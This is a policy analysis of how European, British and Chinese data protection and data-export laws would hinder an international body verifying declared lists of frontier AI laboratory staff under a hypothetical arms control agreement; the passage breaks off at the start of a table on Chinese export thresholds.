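# Data protection and data-export laws as barriers to verifying AI personnel lists

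## What a verifier would ask for and who would have to hand it over

Arms control agreements commonly work through declarations, in which each state reports what it has, and verification, in which somebody else checks the report. Researchers who study how states might agree to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) expect such an agreement to need both. Much of their work concerns the specialised chips on which companies train these systems, but some concerns the people who train them. If an agreement required a state to declare those people by name, that declaration would be a *personnel list*. The *verification body*, an international organisation that the agreement set up or appointed to check declarations, would then want to compare the list with employment records.

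Those records are *personal data*, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. (Chinese law calls it "personal information".) Europe, China and the United States all restrict who may share such data and with whom, and their rules are strictest for recipients abroad. A government could therefore sign an agreement that requires it to hand over records its own law forbids it to release.

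### Why check people as well as chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides the verifier's job in two. The verifier has to confirm that the declared uses of large computing facilities, meaning those the operator has reported, follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three monitor hardware, through security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three depend on the workforce: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the ordinary work of national intelligence agencies.

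One reason to rely on people for evidence is that they are available now. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the hardware layers until engineers improve them substantially, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation. People can also give evidence about things no device will register. For example, an engineer who has worked in both a known data centre and a secret one can describe activity in the secret one that sensors in the known one can't detect. These projects also need a large staff because they use thousands of chips for months at a time, so a violator has to trust many accomplices.

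Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge both likely to be effective, citing strong precedent and the range of claims they can test, from development practices to chip production. Baker and colleagues, whose paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed, call the effectiveness of both methods unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie. The more cautious view seems better here, because Scher and Thiergart themselves assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state. Such a state can coach its witnesses, and if it also chooses them, the interviews are worth very little.

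The measures in the two reports are fairly modest. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblowing as narrowly scoped and non-public, and interviews as a search for inconsistencies, perhaps with better lie detection. They warn that lie detection is open to abuse. Neither report's executive summary proposes a declaration of staff by name, but the methods still require one, because an inspector must know who is there before choosing whom to question, and an official who receives an anonymous tip must be able to find out whether the informant could have seen what he describes.

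Neither summary discusses data protection law. Baker and colleagues' concern with confidentiality is mainly about protecting models, data and code from theft. In their summary, they also warn that verification can centralise information and power, and they list safeguards that include privacy-preserving technology, limits on scope and careful vetting of monitoring devices. Those safeguards do not resolve how an employer in Paris or Beijing could lawfully give its staff records to a foreign inspector.

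Governments have announced nothing close to a personnel list. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington that week, the two presidents agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on a continuing dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives 27 November as the date of that meeting, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement contains this (VOA, *US,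 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* does not mention personnel in its account of the September statements. Personnel are also missing from the topics that a Chinese commentary account, 玉渊谭天, expected for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which were grading risks, reporting incidents and involving more countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

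### The list and the records behind it

Suppose such a treaty existed and covered two laboratories, one in Paris and one in Beijing, each declaring 800 staff. There is no agreed format for a personnel list, but what an inspector would have to do with the list determines which fields it needs.

| Field | Use to the verifier | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Calling the person to an interview | Employment contract, payroll |
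| Date of birth | Telling apart people who share a name | Contract, identity document |
| Identity number | Matching one person across several records; catching invented or duplicate entries | Social insurance and tax filings |
| Employer | Tracing contractors and staff on loan | Contract, invoices from a staffing agency |
| Role | Separating those who build models from those who run the canteen | Job description, contract |
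| Project | Connecting the person with a declared training run | Assignment records, time sheets |
| Dates | Noticing a group that leaves one project together | Payroll history |

Some of these fields disclose more than their labels indicate. A Chinese identity number contains the holder's date of birth, sex and a code for the place of registration. A French social security number contains the holder's sex, year and month of birth, and place of birth. The other fields describe a person, but the project field, when listed for 800 names, also shows how a laboratory divides its effort. A company or a ministry would want to keep that secret even with the names removed.

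The records needed to confirm the list are more intrusive than the list itself. A payslip shows salary, and often bank details and deductions from which a reader can infer family circumstances or illness. Payroll records prove that the laboratory paid somebody, but they are weak evidence of what that person did, which matters most to a verifier. To confirm the role and project fields, an inspector would also need time sheets, building access logs or accounts on the laboratory's computer systems. A company guards these for commercial reasons, and a state may guard them for reasons of its own.

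A state that wants to cheat has more reason to leave real employees off the list than to invent fake ones. An inspector who looks up each listed name in the payroll will catch invented employees but not omitted ones. To find those, the inspector has to start from the payroll and ask why a given person is not on the list. If the Paris laboratory belongs to a company with 2,000 employees, the inspector would have to open the records of 1,200 people who, according to the declaration, have nothing to do with frontier AI. They have a stronger claim to privacy than the 800 on the list, but a check that excludes them will miss the most likely form of cheating. Sampling or coded lists could reduce the exposure but would make the check less certain.

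Many AI researchers already publish under their own names and describe their jobs on professional networking sites, but a leaked list would be more complete and would confirm those details. A foreign intelligence service or a rival company could see who holds which job, including the security engineers and system administrators who never sign a paper, and could try to recruit them. Identity numbers and dates of birth would help them find debts, relatives abroad or other means of coercion. In the worst case, the list could be used to choose targets for violence, as happened to nuclear scientists in Iran. The risk also affects diplomacy. An incident channel need not include any employee's name, yet in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that the durability of such a channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

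### One record, from employer to inspector

One row of the Paris list describes an engineer who joined the laboratory in March 2025 and works on training runs. Before an inspector can decide to interview her, her row has to be transferred to another party, and legal responsibility for it transfers too.

**From the employer to its own government.** The laboratory holds the row first. Because it decides why and how it uses its staff records, it is their *controller* under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and is responsible for what happens to them. When it gives the row to a French ministry, the data stay in France, so no export rules apply yet. But the laboratory still needs a legal ground for the disclosure. It collected the engineer's details to employ and pay her, and reporting her to an arms control inspectorate is a different purpose.

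The Beijing laboratory is in the same position under China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021. The law's term for the laboratory is *personal information processor*, but under the GDPR a "processor" is a contractor who handles data on the controller's behalf. The Data Security Law (DSL), in force since September 2021, covers data of every kind, so it would apply to the project field even if someone deleted the names.

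**From the government to the verification body.** Once the French ministry has the row, it becomes responsible for it in its own right. Passing the row to the verification body is a *transfer*, which means sending personal data, or giving access to them, to a recipient abroad or to an international organisation. If the body's inspectors read the payroll on a screen at the Paris laboratory, the laboratory has therefore disclosed the data to an international organisation. The laboratory must justify that disclosure itself, because the data did not go through the ministry. The simplest ground for a transfer under the GDPR is an *adequacy decision*, a finding by the European Commission that a country or international organisation protects personal data well enough to receive them freely. The verification body does not exist yet, so it has no adequacy decision. Once created, it would have to obtain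 one or rely on another ground.

Exporting the Beijing list may require a *security assessment*, a review by China's cyberspace regulator. As a list of frontier AI staff, it might also count as *important data*, the Chinese category for data whose leak could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. China's *blocking provisions* also forbid giving information to foreign authorities without Chinese approval. European transfer rules mainly protect the engineer, but these Chinese rules also protect the state, so stronger safeguards for the 800 people on the list would remove only some of the objections to sending it.

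Either government might try to avoid data protection law by invoking a *national-security exemption*, a term that covers two kinds of rule with opposite effects. One exempts an activity from data protection law, which could free a ministry to send the list. The other lets a state withhold information on security grounds, which could block the list or remove the names an inspector most wants.

National law has much less force when the verification body passes personnel data to its inspectors. International organisations usually have immunity from the courts and regulators of their member states, so neither the French data protection authority nor its Chinese counterpart could ordinarily fine the body for carelessness. The body itself is responsible, and it is bound by the treaty that created it, its agreement with the host country, its internal rules and its staff contracts.

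When a Chinese inspector opens the engineer's row, or an American inspector opens a row from Beijing, the legal effect depends on whom the inspector works for and reports to. If the inspector is an employee of the body and keeps its secrets, the access does not legally count as a transfer. If the inspector is on loan from a government and reports back to it, the body has allowed an *onward transfer*, the passing on of received data to a further recipient such as a member state. A contract cannot settle whether an inspector reports to a government in practice. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for instance, obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and Beijing has its own reasons to doubt that an American inspector would keep 800 names secret after returning home. *Pseudonymised data*, records in which codes replace names but somebody can still link each code to a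 person, would limit what a disloyal inspector could disclose, though the interview would eventually reveal who the engineer is.

Before sending the engineer's row, the French ministry has to know who will be able to read it and what stops them from passing it on, because the GDPR's protection extends to onward transfers.

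## European law: sending employees' names to an international body

Under the GDPR, the Paris laboratory needs a lawful reason to disclose the engineer's row to anyone, and whoever sends the row on to the verification body needs a lawful way to transfer it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national data protection authorities issue common guidance, treats these as two steps of one test in its *Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46 (2) (a) and 46 (3) (b)* (2020). An exporter must first have a legal basis for using the data and comply with the regulation's general rules, and then meet the conditions of Chapter V, which governs transfers.

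Passing one step does not help with the other. Even if a French statute orders the laboratory to report its staff, the verification body must still qualify as an acceptable recipient. A finding that the body protects data well does not give the laboratory grounds to disclose its payroll records.

### A lawful reason to disclose the row

The laboratory could ask the 800 people for consent, the first of six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent must be freely given, however, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer who pays and promotes them. An employee could withdraw consent at any time, and the laboratory would then have to stop sending that person's name. Relying on consent would also hinder verification, because if 60 of the 800 refused, an inspector could not tell which of them wanted privacy and which were following the laboratory's instructions.

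A private company might try two other grounds. The first is necessity for performing a contract, but the laboratory can employ and pay the engineer without telling an arms control inspectorate about her. The second is the company's legitimate interest in proving that it obeys the agreement. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with law enforcement agencies when the sharing is unrelated to its business. A laboratory that would lose its licence by breaching the agreement has a better argument than Meta had. Still, any of the 800 could object, and the laboratory would have to weigh each objection.

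That leaves a legal duty, under Article 6(1)(c), or a task in the public interest, under Article 6(1)(e). The laboratory would rely on the first and the ministry on the second. Article 6(3) requires both to have a basis in EU law or in the law of a member state to which the controller is subject. That law must pursue a public interest and be proportionate to its aim. A letter from the verification body is therefore not enough, even if the agreement gives that body clear rights. France would have to write the duty into its own law, most safely with a statute that specifies which employers report, which fields they fill in and which ministry receives them. The statute could also authorise the change of purpose, since Article 6(4) lets a controller reuse data for an incompatible purpose if a necessary and proportionate law provides for it.

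Proportionality is easier to show for the 800 people on the list than for their 1,200 colleagues, whose records an inspector would open only to look for engineers left off the list. Parliament could probably justify that check, but would be wise to limit what the inspector first sees of those records, perhaps to job title and department.

The choice of legal ground also affects whether the engineer can object. Article 21 gives her that right when a controller relies on a public task, but not when it relies on a legal duty. She could therefore object to the ministry's use of her row, and the ministry would have to show compelling grounds for continuing, but she could not object to the laboratory's report.

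An agreement with staff representatives can't replace the statute. Article 88 of the GDPR allows national laws and collective agreements to set more specific rules for employees' data, but the Court of Justice has read it strictly. In a 2023 case about livestreamed school lessons in the German state of Hesse, it held that such rules must contain specific safeguards for employees and not merely repeat the GDPR. In *K GmbH*, decided in December 2024, it held that a works agreement must also meet the GDPR's ordinary requirements, including that the use of the data is necessary. A works council could therefore negotiate better protection for the people on the list, but the laboratory would still need a legal duty to send their names.

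Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR also require the controller to tell staff about the disclosure, including its purpose, legal basis and recipients, and any planned transfer to an international organisation. One of the exceptions may apply where a law expressly provides for the disclosure and protects the people concerned. But the EDPB says that a ministry sending data abroad under an international agreement should inform people individually, and that a general notice on its website is not enough.

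This duty to notify employees makes it difficult to keep the list secret, which some governments will dislike, but it may help the verifier. If 800 people receive a notice and an engineer who works on training runs does not, she can infer that her employer has left her off the list. She could then report the omission through a whistleblower programme of the kind that Baker and colleagues propose.

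### When an inspector in Paris counts as a foreign recipient

The second step matters only if there is a transfer, a term the GDPR does not define. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions. The exporter must be subject to the GDPR for the processing in question. It must disclose the data, or make it available, to another controller or processor. The recipient must be an international organisation or be in a third country, meaning one outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

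Letting inspectors read the payroll at the Paris laboratory may count as a transfer even if the agreement forbids them to take copies and no file leaves the building. The first condition for a transfer is met, because the laboratory is a French employer using its own staff records. The second may be met too. The EDPB counts remote access as a possible transfer even when the recipient only sees the data on a screen, and its examples of making data available include opening an account and handing over a password. An inspector at the laboratory's own terminal would have the same access to the data as a remote viewer.

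The hope depends on the third condition. Its wording requires other recipients to be in a third country but sets no location for an international organisation, so such an organisation seems to meet the condition wherever its inspectors sit. None of the EDPB's twelve worked examples involves an international organisation, but the condition's purpose supports this reading. The EDPB explains that the condition is meant to preserve protection when data leave the European legal framework, and mentions the difficulty of enforcing the GDPR against recipients abroad. Enforcement against an organisation with immunity is as difficult in Paris as it is in Geneva, which is outside the EU.

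The European Patent Organisation offers the best practical evidence that Chapter V of the GDPR covers transfers to international bodies even within the EU. Its headquarters are in Munich, yet the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision so that data could flow to it freely. Reading the names on site is still worthwhile because it reduces the risk of leaks, but it does not exempt the laboratory from Chapter V.

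Interviews are a partial exception. When a person gives her own data directly to a recipient, the EDPB does not count it as a transfer, because she is not a controller or processor exporting data. An engineer who tells an inspector her name and describes her job is in roughly that position. If she brings the project's staffing plan on her employer's instructions, she is probably acting as part of the laboratory, so the laboratory is disclosing the plan.

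Having every engineer register directly with the verification body might avoid the transfer rules. But a state that wanted to hide people would tell them not to register, and the inspector would again need the payroll to catch them.

The records may also be abroad already. If the Paris laboratory belongs to an American company, the parent may store all its subsidiaries' staff files in one central database. The EDPB gives a nearly identical example of a transfer to a third country, involving an Irish subsidiary. The group must have a lawful way to make that transfer, but this does not automatically allow the parent to show the files to an inspector, because Article 44 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*) also applies the transfer conditions to onward transfers.

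### An adequacy decision for the body

An adequacy decision would be the most convenient route, because both the ministry and the laboratory could then send data to the body without further authorisation. Article 45 requires the Commission to assess respect for human rights, government access to data, remedies for individuals and independent supervision, and to review its finding at least every four years. The Court of Justice requires protection to be essentially equivalent to the EU's, though not identical.

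The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1382* (2025), on the European Patent Organisation, was its first adequacy decision for an international organisation rather than a country. Inside Privacy's *Adequacy Decision for the European Patent Organisation* (2025), a note by Covington lawyers, calls the decision an important precedent. The organisation had adopted new data protection rules in June 2021. The Commission began the procedure to adopt the decision in March 2025 and finished in July.

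The patent body was a favourable candidate. Its rules follow EU law closely and define personal data identically. It has a data protection officer and a separate data protection board to supervise compliance. People who dispute its final decision on a complaint can go to arbitration, and those who suffer damage can claim compensation. Much of the data it handles, such as the names of inventors on patent applications, is also due for publication.

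Even so, the regulators had doubts, which would be more serious for a body that checks AI laboratories. The main one concerns data sent to member states. The patent organisation's rules distinguish a "transmission" to an authority of a member state from a "transfer" to an outsider. For a transmission, the recipient must show that it needs the data, and the organisation must be able to show that sending them is proportionate. The EDPB's *Opinion 07/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) observed that the rules did not expressly forbid transmissions that undermine the level of protection, and asked the Commission to clarify what safeguards applied.

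The European Commission responded in part with internal guidance that data must remain protected after it is transmitted. It also noted that all 39 member states are party to the European Convention on Human Rights and to the Council of Europe's data protection convention, Convention 108. An AI verification body could not offer that reassurance, because China and the United States, the members whose access would worry Europeans most, are party to neither convention. The body would have to provide the same protection through its own rules, which in practice would mean not letting its member governments see records that name employees.

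The patent organisation has immunity, but its founding protocol also obliges it to cooperate with member states' authorities, and its president has discretion over how to answer their requests. The EDPB asked the Commission to clarify how this duty fits with immunity, particularly for law enforcement and national security requests. For a patent office, the duty mostly concerns staff pensions, taxes and court cases. If an AI agreement copied the cooperation clause, a member state's intelligence service could try to use it to obtain the names of another state's security engineers. The drafters should leave the clause out, or at least exclude personnel records from it.

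Timing is a further obstacle. The Commission examined the patent organisation's practice as well as its rules, and Article 45 refers to the "effective functioning" of independent supervision. A verification body in its first year would have little practice to assess. If the agreement requires declarations within months of entering into force, the parties will need another route for the first ones and cannot count on an adequacy decision for the later ones. The Commission can also suspend or repeal its decision, and a national data protection authority with doubts about the decision can have the question brought before the courts. An inspection regime that relied on the decision alone could lose access to European records if the EU Court of Justice ruled the decision invalid.

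### Writing the safeguards into the treaty

The states could instead put data protection rules into the agreement itself. Under Article 46(2)(a), a legally binding and enforceable instrument between public authorities or bodies is a sufficient safeguard, and a data protection authority doesn't need to approve it first. The EDPB interprets this to cover treaties and international organisations. This looks like the natural route for the French ministry, since the governments would be negotiating a treaty anyway.

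It is less certain that the laboratory could use the instrument to show its payroll directly to an inspector. Article 46(2)(a) requires the instrument to be between public bodies but does not explicitly require the exporter to be one of them, so a private company might be able to rely on a treaty its government has signed. The EDPB's guidelines do not settle the point because they cover only transfers between public bodies and expressly exclude transfers from private entities.

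A cautious laboratory would want the ministry to collect the records and grant access to them itself. The verification body may distrust this arrangement, because a ministry that wanted to cheat could edit the records first. The alternative is a contract between the laboratory and the verification body. The Commission's standard clauses for such contracts require the recipient to accept the authority of European courts and regulators, which an organisation with immunity will usually refuse. Under Article 46(3)(a), the laboratory and the body could write their own clauses, but the French data protection authority, the CNIL, would have to authorise them.

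For treaties between public bodies, the EDPB has drawn up a list of minimum safeguards. The right-hand column applies them to the Paris list.

| Safeguard | What the EDPB expects in the agreement | Effect on a personnel list |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Specific purposes; any further use must be compatible, and the sender must hear of it first and be able to oppose it | Inspectors can check a declaration but cannot use it to recruit staff, refuse visas or draw up sanctions |
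| Minimisation | Only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary | A contract may confirm the employer field without a payslip that also shows bank details |
| Retention | No indefinite storage of identifiable data; a maximum period if no other rule sets one | The body needs a reason to keep old lists, such as noticing that a group has left a project |
| Onward transfer | A general ban; any exception normally needs the sender's express permission and the same safeguards at the recipient | France could stop the body from circulating names to other member states |
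| Individual notice | The sending authority informs people individually, with limited exceptions | The ministry writes to the 800, or a law gives it an adequate reason not to |
| Redress | A complaints procedure, independent review and, in principle, a remedy in court | An engineer whose name leaks can seek compensation from somebody |
| Supervision | Internal checks and an independent overseer | The body needs a watchdog that takes no instructions from its director or member states |

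Several of these suit an arms control agreement quite well. Purpose limits and bans on onward transfer protect both the engineer and a government that fears espionage. Retention limits are harder to accommodate, because an inspector who wants to know whether 30 people left a declared project together two years ago has to have kept the list from that time. The EDPB permits storage for as long as the purpose requires, so the agreement should state from the beginning that comparison with past lists is one of its purposes.

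The termination rules could cause more trouble. If the two sides can't resolve a dispute about data protection, the EDPB expects the sending authority to be able to suspend or end the transfers until it considers the problem solved. The recipient must commit to returning or deleting the data if this happens. This protection is sensible for ordinary administrative cooperation, but in an arms control agreement it gives a state a lawful excuse to stop declaring its staff, and even to recover old declarations, just when an inspector begins to find inconsistencies in them. The drafters could reduce the danger by letting an independent panel decide within a few weeks whether a complaint justifies suspension, and by sealing the disputed records in the meantime. It is uncertain whether European regulators would accept this, since their text leaves the judgement to the sender.

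The EDPB also limited these guidelines to administrative cooperation, so they do not cover transfers in the area of public security, defence or state security. It is unclear whether a personnel list falls under that exclusion, because it serves international security but concerns civilian employees of a private company, and the ministry of industry might collect it. If France classed the whole exercise as state security, the GDPR might not apply, under Article 2(2)(a), but the negotiators would then have no agreed list of safeguards to offer the staff. Most governments would do better to plan for the GDPR to apply and treat any exemption as a fallback.

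### An arrangement without a treaty

Two governments that are not ready for a treaty might try a pilot inspection under a memorandum of understanding. Article 46(3)(b) permits transfers under such an administrative arrangement between public bodies if it gives individuals enforceable and effective rights. The CNIL would have to authorise the arrangement, after a procedure that involves the other European authorities.

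A memorandum is normally not binding. Christopher Kuner, a professor of law in Brussels who works on international data transfers, wrote during the consultation on the guidelines that it is hard to see how a non-binding arrangement can provide enforceable rights (Kuner, 2020, *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46(2)(a) and 46(3)(b)*). The EDPB answers in the final text that the rights may come from elsewhere. The receiving authority can give assurances that its domestic law already provides them, and an international organisation can give assurances about its internal rules. Where neither provides them, the EDPB recommends a binding agreement.

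That leaves little room for AI personnel lists. A new verification body would start without internal rules, and if the recipient were an American or Chinese ministry, the CNIL would have to be satisfied that a French engineer could enforce her rights there. European audit regulators have used arrangements of this kind with an American counterpart, so the route works between established authorities with a narrow purpose. It might suit a trial with a few dozen volunteers' records, but it is a weak permanent basis for declaring 800 people by name.

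### The dispute over immunity

Most of these routes require that someone independent can correct the verification body. International organisations resist this by citing their immunity. If a French judge could order the body to delete a record, so could a judge in any other member state, including a state whose laboratory was under investigation.

In May 2020, Kuner complained mainly that the EDPB's draft had overlooked the problem. The draft treated foreign ministries and international organisations alike, although international law governs the latter, and Kuner noted that it never used the words "international law". He also warned that its rule on onward transfers could impede international organisations' work, because other organisations might refuse to accept obligations modelled on the GDPR. He asked the EDPB to accept complaint procedures that organisations run themselves.

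The United Nations took a harder position. Commenting on the same draft on behalf of the UN's organisations, its secretariat argued that the UN Charter and the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities keep European data protection law from applying to the UN. It also said that European states should not impose that law indirectly by attaching conditions to the data they send.

The final guidelines met part of this criticism. The EDPB now states that the GDPR is without prejudice to the immunities of international organisations, but that European public bodies sending data to them must still follow the transfer rules. It accepts that an organisation may be unable to offer a remedy in court, but the agreement must then provide an alternative, such as binding arbitration, with guarantees essentially equivalent to those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The sender could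 also agree to pay compensation itself. In wording close to what Kuner had suggested, the text mentions redress mechanisms run by international organisations, provided they are independent and effective. An internal watchdog is also acceptable if it is free from instructions, has enough staff and money, and can make decisions that bind the organisation. The guidelines kept the general ban on onward transfers.

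The EDPB and the UN can both claim to be right. European law binds the French ministry and not the organisation, as the EDPB maintains. But if the ministry may send names only to an organisation that accepts European conditions, the organisation is under pressure to accept them, and the UN objected to that pressure. The UN has the stronger complaint because its members settled its immunities in 1946 and it cannot easily renegotiate them. A new verification body is in a better position because its founders can use the same treaty to give it immunity from national courts and to create the independent tribunal that European law requires.

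Human rights law gives them another reason to do so. The EDPB cites *Waite and Kennedy v Germany*, a 1999 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, for the principle that immunity from national courts is not absolute and that people need reasonable alternative ways to protect their rights.

The patent organisation shows what such a tribunal might look like. A person first asks the department that holds the data to review its decision and can then complain to the data protection board. The EDPB was uneasy that the board's opinions do not bind the organisation, and the European Commission's final decision leaves that unchanged. The organisation has to explain in writing if it departs from the board's opinion, however, and the person can then demand arbitration. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague appoints an arbitrator who has worked for neither side.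 The proceedings are closed to the public, the organisation pays the arbitrator's fees, and the award is final and binding. (Employees of the organisation use a different tribunal.)

An AI body could copy most of this, although the procedure is slow. The complainant has three months to request arbitration, and appointing an arbitrator can take another three. An engineer who learns that her name is about to reach a foreign government needs an order within days. The agreement would therefore need an emergency procedure, as well as arbitrators whom the Chinese and US governments both trust with the names.

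### The public-interest exception and its limits

If the states had neither an adequacy decision nor adequate safeguards, the ministry could look at the exceptions in Article 49. Public authorities exercising their powers cannot use three of them, including explicit consent. The most promising of the rest allows a transfer that is necessary for important reasons of public interest. EU law or the law of the controller's member state must recognise that interest, so it isn't enough for the US or Chinese government to consider the inspection important.

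A ratified agreement to limit frontier AI would be good evidence of a public interest. In its 2018 guidelines on the exceptions for data transfers, the EDPB treats an international agreement that recognises an aim and provides for cooperation as a sign that the public interest exists. Repeated transfers would be a problem, however, because the EDPB interprets the exceptions restrictively and says that they mainly relate to occasional, non-repetitive activities. It also says in the 2018 guidelines that transfers under the public-interest exception should not become large-scale and systematic.

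A personnel list would be both. People join and leave, so the ministry would have to update the 800 rows regularly, perhaps every quarter. Making declarations routine also strengthens the argument that the states should have written proper safeguards into the agreement. The exception fits a single urgent case much better. If a whistleblower reported an engineer working at an undeclared site, and the inspector needed her assignment record within the week, France could plausibly send that record alone.

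The laboratory itself has one more exception, for compelling legitimate interests. It applies only when no other route does, the transfer is not repetitive and it concerns a limited number of people, and the laboratory must inform both the regulator and the staff. Regular lists don't qualify because sending them is repetitive. France could also restrict transfers further. Where there is no adequacy decision, Article 49(5) allows a member state to limit transfers of specific categories of data for important reasons of public interest, and a government worried about poaching or espionage might decide that AI personnel records are such a category.

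### Demands from a foreign authority

A country might also demand names directly instead of going through the international body's agreed procedure. For example, an American agency might order the Paris laboratory to name everyone on a particular training run. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a judgment or administrative decision from a third country that requires a transfer can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement in force between that country and the EU or one of its member states. One example is a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which states help each other with investigations.

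Whether the AI agreement is itself the kind of treaty Article 48 requires depends on who receives the right to demand records. If the agreement gives that right only to the verification body, an American agency acting alone cannot rely on it. If the agreement lets member states make direct demands, Article 48 might be satisfied, but the laboratory would still have to pass both steps of the general test. Article 48 also leaves the other grounds for transfer open, so the laboratory may sometimes answer a foreign order, but the order alone is not a sufficient reason to do so.

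The verification body's own requests fall outside the wording of Article 48, because the body is not an authority of a third country. This gives European governments a reason to route every request through it. An American parent company complicates this, since an agency could order the parent in California to hand over the copy of the Paris files stored there. A laboratory that expects such orders should keep the project field out of the group's central database.

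### Britain, France, Switzerland and the proposed amendments

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has loosened parts of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, ministers can approve transfers to a country or an international organisation if its standard of protection is not materially lower than Britain's. The EU's test of essential equivalence sounds stricter, though nobody knows how much the two tests will differ in practice. The act also makes it easier for a British laboratory to take the first step of disclosing data to a public body. If the body says it needs the data for a public task with a basis in law, the laboratory does not have to weigh its employees' interests against that need.

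Under British law, designated international agreements can now also serve as the legal basis for some uses of personal data, and ministers can add agreements to the list. The list so far contains only the agreement with the United States on access to electronic data in serious criminal cases. Ministers could in principle add an AI agreement, which would give a British ministry a more direct basis than Article 6(3) offers in France.

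Britain's freedom is limited in practice because its companies want to keep receiving data from the EU without extra paperwork. Inside Privacy reported that the Commission began preparing new adequacy decisions for Britain in July 2025, after assessing the new act. The Commission adopted them that December. If Britain became an easy route for sending French engineers' names to an international body, the Commission would have a reason to reconsider those decisions.

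France and Switzerland have blocking provisions that apply alongside data protection law. A French law of 1968 forbids people and companies in France to give foreign public authorities economic, industrial or technical information that could harm the country's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests, unless a treaty provides otherwise. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to carry out official acts on Swiss soil for a foreign state or organisation without authorisation. An inspector would therefore need permission from the Swiss authorities before questioning staff at a laboratory in Zurich.

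The GDPR itself may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would have narrowed the definition of personal data, among other changes. The narrower definition could have affected coded personnel lists, but the proposal left the transfer rules in Chapter V alone. Member states objected to parts of the package. In the comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France and Poland both supported keeping the current definition. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomed the removal of several changes from the first compromise text in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but still called for the whole package to be rejected. The May 2026 version of the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists a March 2026 advisory opinion from the European Economic and Social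 Committee as the latest step. The amendments were then still a proposal, and the existing GDPR remained in force.

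## Chinese law: approvals, security assessments and state secrets

Before the Beijing list can leave China, it has to meet the PIPL's export conditions, the DSL's conditions for data that affect national security, and the blocking provisions in both laws. Secrecy law can override the ordinary export rules. Chinese government bodies decide most of the open questions, including what counts as important data, so Beijing could clear the list for export faster than France could. It could also usually withhold the list without breaking its own law.

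### Reporting the staff to a Chinese ministry

The laboratory needs a legal ground for disclosing its staff records before it can export them. China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021) gives the text of the PIPL in Chinese and English. Article 13 lets a company use personal information with consent, to perform a contract or manage its staff, to carry out "statutory duties or obligations", and in a few other cases. The PIPL has no counterpart to the GDPR's legitimate interests ground and no general ground for tasks in the public interest. Telling an arms control ministry who works on training runs would not plausibly count as staff management, and employees can withdraw their consent, as in Europe. China would therefore have to write a reporting duty into its law, as France would.

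Some names are already public, for instance on research papers, and Article 27 of the PIPL lets a company make reasonable use of published information unless the person refuses. The company needs consent, however, if the use would significantly affect the person, as being put on an inspector's list of frontier AI staff probably would. Published papers also rarely give their authors' identity numbers or current projects.

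A demand from abroad does not create a statutory duty, although two American courts have held otherwise. In *Cadence Design Systems v Syntronic* (2022), a magistrate judge read "statutory duties" to include duties under foreign law and ordered a company to produce evidence from China. Another court followed this reasoning in 2023. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* argues convincingly that both courts were wrong, because the statutory-duty ground only removes the need for consent, while a separate article governs requests from foreign authorities. The Chinese judgments that the post cites apply the ground to duties under China's Civil Procedure Law. A laboratory that relied on a letter from the verification body would have to defend the American courts' reading to a Chinese regulator.

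The ministry also needs legal authority to collect the 800 rows. Article 34 of the PIPL confines state bodies to the powers and procedures set out in laws and administrative regulations, so a summit announcement would not be enough.

### The export routes and their thresholds

If the laboratory sends the list directly to the verification body, it has three main routes under Article 38: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), certification by a specialised institution, or a contract with the recipient on the CAC's standard terms. The law also lets the CAC and other lawmakers add other routes.

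These routes were burdensome for employers until March 2024, when new rules exempted many small exports. The table follows the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024). All rows except the last two are for exporters that do not operate critical information infrastructure, a Chinese category for networks whose failure would endanger the country.

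| Data exported since 1 January of the year | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|
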